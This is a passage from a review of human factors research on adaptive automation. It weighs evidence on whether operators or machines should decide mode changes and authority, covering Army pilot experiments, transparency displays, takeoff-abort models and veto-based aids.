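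Recent evidence on choice is limited. Vogl and colleagues searched for aviation research from 2014 to 2023 and found only 13 articles that put adaptive automation to use, out of 2,555 search results that included many duplicates. US Army researchers have since compared voluntary with forced switching among pilots. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) studied a different choice in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. In their simulation of uncrewed vehicles, some operators chose how much the aid explained about its advice, while others received a fixed amount of explanation.

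Tatasciore and colleagues found that letting operators choose how much explanation they saw did not make their use of the aid more accurate than a fixed setting did. More explanation generally helps people judge when to accept advice, though it can also make them too inclined to agree, and operators might have been expected to ask for it when a decision was risky or difficult. The aid's share of the work stayed the same whatever they chose, so the result is only indirect evidence about switching. It does suggest that the benefit of flexibility needs to be demonstrated even when the options are simple.

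### Why the results conflict

The table lists the experiments that compared ways of switching modes. "Override" here means that the operator could refuse or reverse a change the machine had started.

| Experiment | Task | Who switched | Override | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Identifying targets while tracking with a cursor | Operator or computer model | Unclear | Better performance with the computer; operators preferred to choose |
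| Bailey and colleagues | Tracking with a cursor, managing fuel and watching gauges | EEG system or operator, each with yoked controls | No | Operators who chose had more workload and worse fuel control than their yoked partners |
| Montgomery | Controlling reservoirs and watching gauges | Operator, computer or both | Yes, where operators controlled the return to manual | Fewest mode errors with operator switching; more gauges reset with more automation |
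| Process control in noise | Running a highly automated process | Operator, or system responding to events or performance | Unclear | No clear winner; more active management under operator control |
| Clamann | Air traffic control and watching a gauge | Computer, by suggestion or by order | Only with suggestions | Better performance in automated periods that the computer had suggested |
| Kidwell and colleagues | Supervising several aircraft | Operator or performance trigger | Unclear | Operator control slightly better for detecting changes, slightly slower for images |

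The results conflict partly because "operator choice" took very different amounts of work in different experiments. Bailey's participants would have had to press the space bar 270 times to keep the cursor automated for all 45 minutes, whereas Kidwell's participants could choose a level once and leave it. The eight-vessel tracker was closer to Kidwell's system, because a vessel stayed assigned until the operator took it back. Bailey and colleagues suggest that longer automatic periods, or periods whose length operators could set, might have suited people better. Their result is good evidence against asking operators to renew a choice constantly, but weaker evidence against letting them make a lasting choice.

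The machines differed just as much. Morris's computer used a model of human performance, Bailey's responded to brain activity, and Montgomery's applied fixed limits. The same operators might do worse than a good model but easily outperform a crude threshold. Only Bailey's experiments had yoked controls for the machine's choices as well as the operators', so only they provide much evidence about whether the machine's timing was good. In those experiments, the timing made little difference.

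The amount of automation also varied with who or what controlled it. In Montgomery's first experiment, the computer's involvement raised automation use from 19 updates to as many as 53. The machine will therefore look like a better chooser than the operator on any measure that improves with more automation, and a worse one on any measure that improves with more manual work. To separate the effect of the chooser from the effect of the amount, an experimenter could give a third group the operator's average amount of automation at times the machine selects.

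The ability to override may explain some of the remaining differences. Clamann's participants could decline a badly timed change, but Bailey's EEG group could not. Letting the machine start changes and the operator refuse them may avoid more mistakes than leaving the changes to either alone. None of these experiments tested this by giving two groups the same machine-started changes and letting only one group reverse them.

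None of these experiments measured whether each signal was matched to the right ship over many updates, which is what matters most in tracking contacts. Clamann's air traffic task is the most similar to contact tracking. When two ships pass each other, the system or operator can mix up their signals, and the error can stay hidden long after a mode change. An experiment on contact tracking would therefore have to follow each ship well past the mode change and count the wrong matches that began at that point.

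## Asking first or switching unasked: effects on trust and awareness

An aid that decides when to change modes can ask the operator first or switch unasked. Clamann's experiment with novices favoured asking, though the comparison was not strictly fair. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2025), Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested both with qualified pilots at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, and also varied how much of its reasoning the aid showed. Asking first had some clear benefits, but the effects of showing reasons are harder to establish because the published averages do not match part of the summary.

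### Four tasks and a workload model

Twenty-four Army aviators with an average of about 2,590 flight hours did four tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a central square (the tracking task), turned off warning lights by pressing the matching buttons, kept two fuel tanks near a target level, and retuned a radio when a recorded voice used their call sign. Each pilot did four ten-minute sessions, one for each combination of two kinds of handoff and two kinds of display.

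The aid was triggered by a workload model, for which the researchers had calculated a score for each of 192 combinations of subtasks. Because the computer ran the tasks from a script, it could score the last ten seconds and project the score five seconds ahead. When the score rose above an upper limit, the aid picked the task whose automation would reduce it most. When the score fell below a lower limit, the aid picked a task to give back. An aid on a ship would have no script from which to project workload, so its timing would probably be worse.

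With voluntary handoff, the aid turned a task's switch red to suggest automating the task, or green to suggest that the pilot take it back, and the pilot decided whether to do so. With forced handoff, the aid made the change itself, and the pilot could not refuse it, reverse it or automate any other task.

The opaque display showed only the switches. The transparent display added a panel with the current workload score and the limits at which the aid would act. The panel also gave pilots limited control over how the aid made its decisions.

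The aid was 80% reliable on three tasks and 85% reliable on cursor tracking, about as good as a novice or slightly better. These percentages are target scores, and they do not mean that the aid failed on one attempt in five. Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024), in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery*, give the formula for the warning lights:

score = (time limit − reaction time) ÷ time limit × 100

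With a five-second limit, an aid set to 80 puts out each light after one second. On the tracking task, where a circle four units off target scores zero, an aid set to 85 keeps the circle 0.6 units away. For the 2025 experiment, the researchers added some visible or audible mistakes, such as static when the aid tuned the radio to the wrong channel. The pilots therefore had steady, mediocre help. They might have reacted differently to an aid that was excellent for an hour and then mixed up two ships.

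### What changed when the aid asked

The researchers measured situation awareness with SAGAT, the freeze-and-question method, and scored perception, comprehension and projection (anticipating what comes next) separately. The table gives the average scores, out of 1 for the three awareness measures and out of 100 for the tasks.

| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
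|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Radio | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Cursor tracking | 79.0 | 79.7 | 79.3 | 79.9 |
| Fuel | 77.5 | 82.7 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Warning lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

Comprehension was much better with voluntary handoff, at 0.85 and 0.82 against 0.70 and 0.57 (p < 0.001). This result may be narrower than the word "comprehension" implies. In the example question that Vogl and colleagues give, pilots had to identify which tasks the automation had handled during the previous round. Pilots who had just operated a switch had good reason to remember it. If all the questions were like this one and were scored task by task, guessing would give about 0.5, so the pilots who scored 0.57 would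 have known little about which tasks the automation had been doing.

The result is useful even on this narrow reading. Montgomery's participants made fewer mode errors when they did all the switching themselves, but they also used much less automation. The Army pilots had similar amounts of automation on average under both arrangements, and in both the computer decided when to suggest or make a switch. An operator who does not know which ships the software is following cannot know which tracks to check for its mistakes.

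Radio scores also rose with voluntary handoff, from 48 to 62 with the opaque display and from 41 to 77 with the transparent one (p < 0.001). These scores combine the pilot's work with the machine's, but most of the improvement with the transparent display probably came from the pilots. If they scored 41 by hand and the machine scored 80, the machine would have had to handle about 92% of the radio work to bring the average up to 77, but the automation was on for only about 9% of the time in that condition.

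Cursor tracking hardly changed, perhaps because a pilot needs to know little to resume it. A pilot who gets the joystick back can see where the circle is and move it, but one who gets the radio back halfway through a message may have missed the call sign or the channel. Vogl and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, unasked handoffs should harm contact tracking more than cursor tracking, because resuming a ship's track also requires knowing its history.

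Perception, however, was slightly better with forced handoff than with voluntary handoff (0.62 and 0.66 against 0.51 and 0.60, p = 0.02). Pilots also looked back at the cursor task more often when handoffs were forced, which Vogl and colleagues count as a sign of good awareness. Considering suggestions may have taken some of the pilots' attention away from the rest of the screen, or the uncertainty of forced handoffs may have kept them watching it.

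The workload ratings showed no such drawback. NASA-TLX workload averaged 60.8 with voluntary handoff and 61.6 with forced handoff. Ratings that the pilots gave every 30 seconds were also slightly lower with voluntary handoff, though not significantly. Choosing the mode did raise workload ratings for Bailey's participants, but they had to notice for themselves that they needed help and ask again every ten seconds. The Army aid detected when help was needed and suggested it, so the pilots only had to decide. Operators may therefore be able to keep the choice of mode without much extra work if the machine alerts them when to consider it.

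### Whether the pilots trusted the aid more

Vogl and colleagues conclude that trust depends mainly on the handoff method. A test of all their trust measures combined found a difference between voluntary and forced handoff (p = 0.002), but the separate measures support this conclusion much less. The pilots' ratings of how well the system performed averaged 4.2 out of 7 with voluntary handoff and 4.0 with forced, and their ratings of how well they understood it averaged 5.1 with both. Neither rating differed significantly between the two methods.

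Most of the evidence comes from eye tracking. Vogl and colleagues measured what share of their gaze time pilots spent on a task while it was automated, and took a smaller share to mean more trust.

| Looking time during automation | Forced | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 25.6% | 13.0% |
| Radio | 17.1% | 11.9% |
| Cursor tracking | 11.6% | 10.1% |
| Warning lights | 6.2% | 2.8% |

The differences were all in the same direction, but only the one for fuel was significant after correction for multiple tests, and only barely (p = 0.049). Much of that difference came from the forced handoff condition, in which pilots spent 33% of the time looking at the automated fuel task with the transparent display, compared with 18% with the opaque one.

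Less monitoring can indicate trust or complacency, and an aid that performs like a novice probably needs some checking. Pilots under forced handoff also had reason to monitor the aid even if they trusted it, because it could return a task at any moment. A pilot who might suddenly have to balance two fuel tanks would benefit from knowing their levels.

How the researchers calculated the measure raises another doubt. They describe it as the proportion of looking time that pilots spent monitoring a task while it was automated. If that means the share of all looking at the fuel task that fell within automated periods, the figure depends on how long those periods lasted. A pilot who watched the tanks equally closely throughout would score 13% if the task was automated for 13% of the session and 26% if it was automated for 26%, with the same trust in both cases. The published averages do not include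 how long each task was automated, so readers cannot use them to rule out this effect.

Vogl and colleagues treat frequent looks at the fuel and cursor tasks as a sign of good situation awareness, but treat time spent looking at those tasks during automation as a sign of low trust. A pilot who monitors an automated fuel tank would therefore score high on situation awareness and low on trust. Both scores could be accurate, but in that case a designer should not aim for the highest possible trust score.

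Other work does find that people who trust automation more watch it less. In a driving simulator experiment, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), participants with higher trust turned to a tablet sooner and paid less attention to the speedometer and central mirror. They paid less attention to these instruments both while the car was driving itself and while they were taking back control, when they most needed them. The experiment supports using gaze as a sign of trust, but it gives no reason to treat less monitoring as an improvement.

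Questionnaires may not predict what people do. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, gave 17 Army aviators the same four tasks. The pilots could automate any task at any time, and a prompt appeared when their performance fell below a threshold. Neither their general tendency to trust automation nor their trust in this system predicted how much they used the automation. They also used it about equally at 70% and 90% reliability, much as most of McFadden's participants kept using a tracker that had got worse.

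The kind of task mattered more. Ranes and colleagues recorded whether each pilot switched on automation unprompted for each task in each of four trials, giving 68 opportunities per task. Pilots did so 59 times for fuel and 51 times for cursor tracking, but only 25 times for the radio and 24 for the lights. Fuel and tracking need continuous attention, so automating them frees more of it.

Pilots were more likely to accept a prompt when they rated their workload higher, which is encouraging for an aid that asks first. This does not show that they judged the suggestions well, because busy people may also accept advice to avoid thinking about it.

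Automation that pilots started themselves was associated with more total use than automation they started after a prompt. Ranes and colleagues take this as evidence that the operator's control matters. But pilots could switch the automation on themselves from the first second, while prompts appeared only after performance had dropped. In a five-minute trial, an earlier start leaves more time for the automation to run, with or without a prompt.

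### Consent compared with compulsion

In the main Army experiment, voluntary handoff let pilots know about a change before it happened, decline it, and reverse it later, while forced handoff allowed none of these. The better comprehension and radio scores could have come from any of these three differences, or from all of them together.

The experiment therefore compares handoffs that pilots agree to with forced ones. It does not test an aid that switches unasked but lets the operator veto or reverse the change. Such an aid might keep most of the benefit. If pilots did badly under forced handoff because they could not take the radio back in the middle of a message, being able to switch back would solve the problem. If they did badly because they had not noticed the change, this option would help much less, because they would not know there was anything to reverse.

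A third and a fourth condition could separate these explanations. In the third, the aid would make the same changes as under forced handoff, but the pilot could use the switches to reverse them. In the fourth, the aid would warn the pilot a few seconds before each change, but the pilot could not refuse it. Better scores in the fourth condition would suggest that notice helps, while better scores only in the third would suggest that pilots need control. Until someone tests these conditions, the results are strong evidence against locking operators out but only weak evidence against letting a machine switch first.

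The experiment also had no yoked controls. Pilots with voluntary handoff could ignore suggestions, so the two conditions differed in when automation came on as well as in whether pilots agreed to it. Average use was similar, at roughly 12% of the time with voluntary handoff and 10% with forced handoff. But modelled workload was nearly the same for every pilot with forced handoff (a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.6 points) and varied widely with voluntary handoff (more than 8 points).

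Some pilots evidently let their modelled workload rise well beyond the level at which the aid would have stepped in. They may have known they could cope, or they may have missed the red switch. The difference matters to designers because an aid that asks first can leave an operator without help until they answer, even though it did better on average in this experiment.

Vogl and colleagues recommend making voluntary handoff the default, reserving forced handoff for emergencies, and giving the pilot a quick way to resume control. These recommendations are reasonable, but the study's results support only the first. The study did not simulate an emergency that a pilot failed to handle, and its forced condition had no quick way to resume control.

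### Did the transparent display make things worse?

In an earlier review, Vogl and colleagues recommended that adaptive aids explain their decisions and signal clearly when and why control is shifting. They expected the transparent display to lower workload and improve awareness. In their summary of the experiment, however, they report that the transparent display raised workload and made multitasking less efficient, while the opaque one gave better comprehension and projection.

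The averages support only the claim about comprehension, which was 0.78 with the opaque display and 0.70 with the transparent one, and that difference comes mostly from the forced sessions. Projection averaged 0.29 with the opaque display and 0.63 with the transparent one, so it appears to have been much better with the display the summary criticises.

The multitasking figures have a similar problem. Vogl and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the performance scores so that every measure would rise with workload. An efficiency of −0.83 in their table is therefore better than one of −0.62. With the signs removed, efficiency averaged 0.63 with the opaque display and 0.80 with the transparent one. Warning-light scores were also slightly higher with the transparent display, at 67.5 against 65.2. The displays differed significantly on only these two workload measures. Questionnaire ratings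 were nearly identical, at 61.4 for the opaque display and 61.0 for the transparent one.

The mismatch may come from a later step in the analysis, in which Vogl and colleagues combined the measures into one score for workload and another for awareness. The opaque sessions scored higher on both, which the researchers interpreted as good. But the reversed multitasking figure counts positively towards the workload score, and projection counts negatively towards the awareness score. A high workload score should therefore go with poorer multitasking, and a high awareness score with poorer projection, as the averages suggest.

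Alternatively, the table's column labels may be reversed. Swapping "opaque" and "transparent" would make the projection and multitasking results agree with the summary, but the comprehension result, which currently agrees, would then contradict it. Settling the matter would require checking the original data.

The averages are also weak evidence for the transparent display. In the opaque, forced condition, projection scores averaged 0.21 with a standard deviation of 0.41, which is almost the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average. Nearly all the pilots must have scored close to 0 or close to 1, as would happen if each of the 24 answered a single question and five got it right. Scores in the other three conditions were much less extreme, so the questions or the scoring may have differed. The example of a projection question, how many seconds remained until the next workload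 prompt, also has little to do with anticipating what the aid or the aircraft will do.

Other research gives little reason to expect transparency to increase workload much. The reviews cited in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* (2024) associate more transparency with more accurate use of automation, without longer decisions or higher workload ratings. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, which Vogl and colleagues cite when discussing the possible drawbacks of transparency, reports that most studies have found that it either shortens decisions or leaves their length unchanged. Those studies mostly concern advice on a single decision, and a pilot with four simultaneous tasks has less time to read a panel. An increase in workload is still plausible in such conditions,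 but the Army figures do not establish one.

### Letting operators choose how much to see

Showing an explanation only when the operator wants it can limit the burden it adds. Vogl and colleagues suggest this mainly for training and quieter phases of flight. Tatasciore and colleagues tested it with students who chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 150 missions, helped by an aid whose recommendations were right 80% of the time. At the low setting, the display showed how much weight the aid gave to travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. The high setting also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each point and how it had calculated the scores, so a careful participant could spot a missing or miscalculated factor.

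When participants could choose, they selected the high setting on 39% of missions in the first experiment, which had 73 participants, and 43% in the second, which had 88. The high setting added no waiting time and no significant clutter. Twelve people in the first experiment and 21 in the second never selected it. In the first experiment, participants chose it more often for missions they had rated as difficult, but hardly more often when a mistake would cost them more money (40% versus 37%).

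Letting participants choose the setting did not help them use the advice more accurately than either fixed setting did. In the first experiment, they accepted correct recommendations 91% of the time when they could choose, 92% with the high setting fixed and 88% with the low setting fixed. They did not get better at rejecting wrong recommendations, and they became more inclined to agree with the aid, whatever it recommended.

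Whether such an inclination matters depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time and people accept its correct advice 92% of the time instead of 88%. They then make 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 more good decisions per 100 missions. Each percentage point drop in how often they reject wrong advice loses 0.2 good decisions per 100 missions, so a 16-point drop would cancel the gain. But if accepting wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting correct advice, a drop of only 1.6 points would cancel it. Explanations that make people agree more readily could therefore be good for routine routing and bad for deciding whether a contact is hostile.

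The experiments were not an ideal test of choice. The high setting did not clearly improve overall accuracy even when it was fixed, so participants had little to gain by choosing it well. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled these results with those of their four earlier experiments, the fixed high setting did improve accuracy, and it also shortened decisions, lowered workload ratings and raised trust. Accuracy improved because participants accepted correct advice more often, but they did not reliably get better at rejecting wrong advice.

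Choosing may have added some work. Participants in the first experiment rated their workload higher when they could choose, but those in the second, who gave ratings after every mission, did not. In the second experiment, trust was higher with a free choice than with the low setting fixed, but no higher than with the high setting fixed. If an explanation takes no extra resources to show, leaving it on seems at least as good as making people ask for it. But the participants were novices who made one decision at a time, and experienced operators might learn when an explanation is worth reading.

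### Showing the mode and the reason for a change

An explanation of a mode change tells the operator who is doing what and when that may change again, whereas an explanation of advice helps the operator judge a recommendation. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends that a display always show the current mode, the system's goal in that mode and what would make it switch. It also calls for clear notice of every change. These are design guidelines rather than experimental results, but the Army pilots' comprehension scores under forced handoff suggest why they are needed.

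On a contact display, much of this information could fit beside the ship's marker. A coloured outline could show that the software is handling the ship, and a short label could give the reason it took over, such as an overdue update. The operator could then tell which ships to leave alone without a graph of modelled workload. In a busy period, the label would also take less attention than a separate panel, although none of the experiments described here compared the two.

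Better information about the aid does not necessarily lead to appropriate trust. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which surveys research on autonomous ships, finds that explanations improve operators' understanding more consistently than their trust. That may be acceptable if the aid deserves only moderate trust. But a label that accurately explains why the software took over tracking a ship is not evidence that the software is still following the right one. To judge that, the operator needs to see the ship's recent track and any nearby signals that the software could have mistaken for the ship.

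## Who decides when there is no time to ask

Asking the operator first works only if the operator has time to answer. The Army pilots who could accept or decline each handoff kept better track of what the automation was doing, but they lost only a few points on a simulated task if they replied slowly. Other tasks leave the operator only a second or two. The automation may then act too late if it waits for consent, but acting without consent risks responding to a false alarm.

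Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, has argued since the 1990s that neither the human nor the machine should always have the final say. In the approach he calls situation-adaptive, authority passes between them as circumstances change. He doubts that the principle of human-centred automation is right for every occasion.

The experiments Inagaki cites give some support both to letting people switch the automation on and to letting the computer do it. Harris and colleagues found in 1994 that when workload could rise abruptly, automation might help less if people switched it on themselves than if the computer did. A year earlier, they had found that tired participants were less likely to engage automation even when they were supposed to. Hilburn and colleagues, however, found a slight disadvantage when the computer did the switching. Inagaki concluded that general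 arguments would not settle the question and turned to a case he could model mathematically.

### One or two seconds on the runway

Every aircraft takeoff has a decision speed, V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions. If an engine fails during the takeoff run before the aircraft reaches V1, the standard rule is to stop. If it fails at V1 or above, the pilot should take off anyway and then make an emergency landing.

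The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether to stop and start closing the throttles. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. A pilot who stops too late may run off the end of the runway.

Disasters after abandoned takeoffs are rare. AINonline (2015) cites a US government training aid that covers about 430 million takeoffs between 1958 and 2003. Crews abandoned 143,000 of them, or one in 3,000, and 97 of those ended in fatal accidents or serious damage to the aircraft. Only 21% of the 97 involved engine failure, so a computer with authority over engine failures alone could have made a difference in about 20 of them.

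Aircraft designers already limit what pilots are told during takeoff. Inagaki explains that if an engine catches fire, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft has climbed to 400 feet or until 25 seconds after V1. The pilot still decides what to do, but without an alarm that might prompt a bad decision.

### What the takeoff model compares

Inagaki's model starts from the moment an alert sounds and compares the expected loss when the pilot decides with the expected loss when the computer does. It allows for three difficulties:

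- The sensor can give a false alert.
- The pilot can misread the situation, or hesitate because they cannot tell whether the alert is true.
- Wrong and late decisions have costs, which vary with the situation.

Inagaki proved from these assumptions that airlines should neither fully automate the decision nor always leave it to the pilot. When the aircraft is far below V1, the pilot should decide. When it is almost at V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. Between those speeds, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

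A simplified example with invented numbers shows why speed matters. Suppose that 10% of alerts are false. The computer stops the aircraft at every alert below V1, while the pilot recognises every false alert but hesitates 20% of the time and so decides late.

| | Far below V1 | Almost at V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an unnecessary stop | 10 | 40 |
| Cost of a late decision | 2 | 200 |
| Expected loss if the pilot decides | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | 0.2 × 200 = 40 |
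| Expected loss if the computer decides | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 0.1 × 40 = 4 |

At low speed there is plenty of runway left, so a moment's hesitation does little harm and the pilot's ability to spot a false alert is worth having. Close to V1, hesitation does so much harm that the computer does better than the pilot, even though it acts on every false alert. With these figures, authority should pass to the computer once a late decision is more than half as harmful as an unnecessary stop.

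The answer also depends on how often the pilot hesitates. A pilot who hesitated only 1% of the time would have an expected loss of 2 just below V1, lower than the computer's 4. Inagaki's proof therefore depends on its condition about hesitation. It shows that the computer should decide near V1 when hesitation is likely enough and harmful enough, not that computers decide better than pilots there.

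Applying the model to a real aircraft would require good estimates of how often sensors give false alerts and how often pilots hesitate. Hesitation is hard to estimate because pilots expect engine failures in a simulator but not on a routine flight.

### A better message for the pilot

Changing the display can also reduce hesitation. Modern cockpits show "Engine failure", which means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret the message with little time to decide. Inagaki's model implies that if the pilot is to keep authority throughout, the display needs to show "Go" or "Abort" instead.

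In *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (1999), Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested such a display and found it more effective than the usual caution. But according to Inagaki, decisions were less accurate with the display than when authority could pass between the pilot and the computer.

The new message can go out of date almost immediately. Suppose an aircraft gains 4 knots a second and the pilot takes 1.5 seconds to react. If "Abort" appears 5 knots below V1, the aircraft will be 1 knot above V1 by the time the pilot responds, when the right decision is to go. Inagaki and colleagues suggest that messages that expire so quickly may affect pilots' trust in the automation and their self-confidence. They propose a display that shows how long the advice will remain valid.

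The clearer message also moves some of the judgement to the machine. If the sensor is wrong, the "Abort" message is wrong too, and a pilot who obeys it without checking is no longer using their authority to decide.

### Giving the operator until a deadline

The takeoff model assigns each decision to either the pilot or the computer. When there is slightly more time, a designer can let the operator try first and have the aid act if the operator has not decided by a deadline.

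In a hypothetical example, an operator has to decide what to do about closing ships. The operator decides in time in 80% of cases, and 95% of those decisions are right. The aid always has an answer ready, and 85% of its answers are right. A case that nobody decides in time counts as a failure.

- The operator alone succeeds in 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 of cases.
- The aid alone succeeds in 0.85.
- If the aid acts only when the operator has not decided by the deadline, they succeed in 0.76 + 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.93.

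The operator alone does worse than the aid alone, but together their success rate is 8 percentage points higher than the aid's. The operator handles most of the cases and does better on them than the aid would, and the aid handles those that would otherwise run out of time.

This advantage disappears if the deadline makes operators careless. If they still decide 80% of cases in time but get only 75% of those right, the combined accuracy is 0.60 + 0.17 = 0.77, which is worse than the aid alone.

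The calculation assumes that the aid is equally accurate whether or not the operator finishes in time. That is probably optimistic, because contacts that slow the operator down may also be hard for the aid. If the aid were right in only 60% of the unfinished cases, the combined figure would fall from 0.93 to 0.88.

Letting the operator try first, with the aid deciding any case the operator doesn't finish, is better than using the aid alone only if, on the cases the operator finishes, the operator is right more often than the aid would have been. The aid decides the unfinished cases under both arrangements, so they don't affect the comparison. A designer therefore has to compare the operator and the aid on the finished cases, because the aid's accuracy there may differ from its overall accuracy.

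Getting operators to answer faster therefore doesn't always improve results. If they met every deadline but were right only 80% of the time, overall accuracy would be well below the 93% they achieved by leaving a fifth of the cases to the aid.

The example also treats a wrong action as no worse than no action. That assumption may be close enough for updating a ship's marker, since the operator can correct it at the next update. If the action is firing a weapon, a mistake may do far more harm than letting the deadline pass, so an aid that is right 85% of the time should probably not act.

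### Experiments with a veto

Inagaki describes a computer simulation of a nuclear plant emergency in which Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki compared automation that needs the operator's consent to act, automation that acts unless the operator vetoes it, and automation that acts first and reports afterwards. The simulated operator and automation had to shut off the flow of coolant through a pipe after a steam generator tube ruptured. Across various levels of human and machine reliability, the veto arrangement gave the shortest expected completion time. Acting first and reporting afterwards gave the lowest mental workload.

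Acting first was not also the fastest, perhaps because stopping a mistake takes less time than undoing it. Even for one short procedure, then, the best level of automation can depend on whether a designer cares more about speed or workload. The operators were simulated, so real people might have been slower to use their veto.

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, tested a veto with 12 participants, most of whom had military experience. Each participant supervised four simulated uncrewed aircraft that had to arm and fire at targets within short time windows. Now and then a message changed the plan, for example by removing a target from the list. Each participant did one 30-minute session with seven such changes and another with 13.

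The participants worked with one of four kinds of support, three people to each:

| Support | What it did | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Listed each aircraft's schedule in a table | 1 |
| Passive | Showed the schedules as coloured timelines | 2 |
| Active | Also highlighted busy periods and recommended delays | 4 |
| Super active | Showed the timelines, and armed and fired unless the participant vetoed it | 6 |

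With the super active aid, a box appeared up to 30 seconds before each action and counted down. Participants still had to plan the routes and judge whether each attack was appropriate.

Users of the super active aid had the highest average scores, and their aircraft spent the least time waiting for attention. They also understood the current situation better, though they were no better at predicting what would happen next. Mitchell and colleagues attribute the better understanding to users having fewer actions to perform, which left them more time to watch the map.

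Most of these differences are uncertain because each group had only three people. The overall effect of support type on scores was just short of significant (p = 0.076). In the busier session, the super active group scored significantly higher than the active group, but not significantly higher than the other two groups. The active aid was an unusually weak comparison because its warnings about distant busy periods led people to keep rearranging the whole schedule while urgent tasks waited.

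Some of the improvement in waiting time also came from how it was measured. Mitchell and colleagues measured the delay between when an aircraft was allowed to arm and when it began arming. A machine that arms as soon as the rules allow has almost no delay, whether the decision is good or bad.

The delays without it could still be serious. In one busy session, a participant lost track of an aircraft and left it circling for more than seven minutes, and it missed its last three targets. An aid that waits for consent does not protect against that kind of lapse.

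Mitchell and colleagues' error counts do not establish their claim that the super active aid made people complacent. They report in their summary that its users destroyed more targets that had been taken off the list, and they conclude that people let the machine fire with too little supervision. But all 12 participants together made only eight such errors, seven of them in the busier session. The differences between the kinds of support were far from significant (p = 0.88), and the manual group, which had no machine to supervise, made the most errors.

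A clearer drawback was that the super active group answered their commanders' questions about as slowly as the manual group did. This suggests that supervising a machine they could veto left them little attention to spare.

Participants correctly stopped the aircraft from arming or firing on 13 occasions, but they used the countdown box to veto the action on only five of these. On the other eight, they removed the target from the aircraft's route, although this took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues take this as a sign that people understood the problem well. With so few uses of the countdown box, the experiment provides little evidence about how a countdown works as a safeguard.

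Mitchell and colleagues did not test a machine that waits for permission, because they left out level 5 as too similar to level 6. Their results suggest that it helped to have the machine do the arming and firing, but they don't show whether it should have waited for permission first.

### Warning people or acting for them

A machine can also leave the whole decision to the person and simply give a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compared warnings with automatic action for two situations in driving. In the first, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver does nothing. Let *d* be the chance that the computer recognises the danger, *n* the chance that it correctly notices the driver is not braking, and *r* the chance that the driver responds properly to a warning. Then

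*P*(accident avoided by a warning) = *d* × *n* × *r*

*P*(accident avoided by automatic braking) = *d* × *n*

With invented values of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.80, a warning prevents 74% of accidents and automatic braking prevents 93%. Since *r* cannot be more than 1, automatic braking never does worse than a warning on this measure.

False alarms are equally likely whether the system warns the driver or brakes automatically. A false warning annoys the driver and may teach them to ignore the next one, but false braking can cause a rear-end collision. Inagaki and Sheridan recognise this but still conclude that automatic action is indispensable for preventing accidents when the driver fails to act.

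That conclusion also depends on how often real danger occurs. Suppose danger is present in one of every 1,000 moments when the driver is not braking, and the computer wrongly detects it in 1% of the safe ones. Over 1,000 such moments, automatic braking would prevent 0.19 more accidents than a warning would, but the car would also brake about ten times for no reason. Automatic braking is then the better choice only if the harm of an accident is more than about 50 times the extra harm of braking for no reason rather than giving a false warning. That seems likely for a high-speed crash but may not be true for a minor tracking error.

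In the second situation, the driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up behind, and the machine has to prevent the lane change. Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish hard protection, which ignores the driver's steering for a while, from soft protection, which makes the steering wheel stiffer but still lets the driver turn it. Hard protection prevents more accidents when the computer is right, but it blocks a safe lane change when the computer is wrong.

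### Whether people accept being overruled

Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai tested warnings, automatic braking and hard protection in a driving simulator, with a computer that never misjudged the traffic or the driver. Inagaki and Sheridan report that drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept hard protection, even though it prevented accidents that warnings did not. They suggest that people accept a machine doing what they have failed to do but resist being stopped from doing what they want.

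That is only a conjecture, because the two situations differed in other ways, but it fits tracking aids quite well. An operator might be glad that the software had updated an overdue ship, but much less pleased if it blocked them from matching a signal to the ship they had chosen. In the second case, the operator may also have information that the software lacks, such as what the ship's captain has just said on the radio.

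Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, asked participants to rate their trust in automation that could take safety actions without letting them intervene. Trust did not decline when the automation was completely reliable. When it was highly but not completely reliable, participants tended to lower their ratings. No sensor or program is completely reliable, so designers should expect some loss of trust in practice.

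Itoh and colleagues also found that trust fell when participants disagreed with the automation, even if the automation was right. This is a problem for any aid with authority to overrule people, because it can correct an operator's mistake only by disagreeing, which lowers the operator's trust. An aid that always did what the operator was about to do would save time but correct no mistakes.

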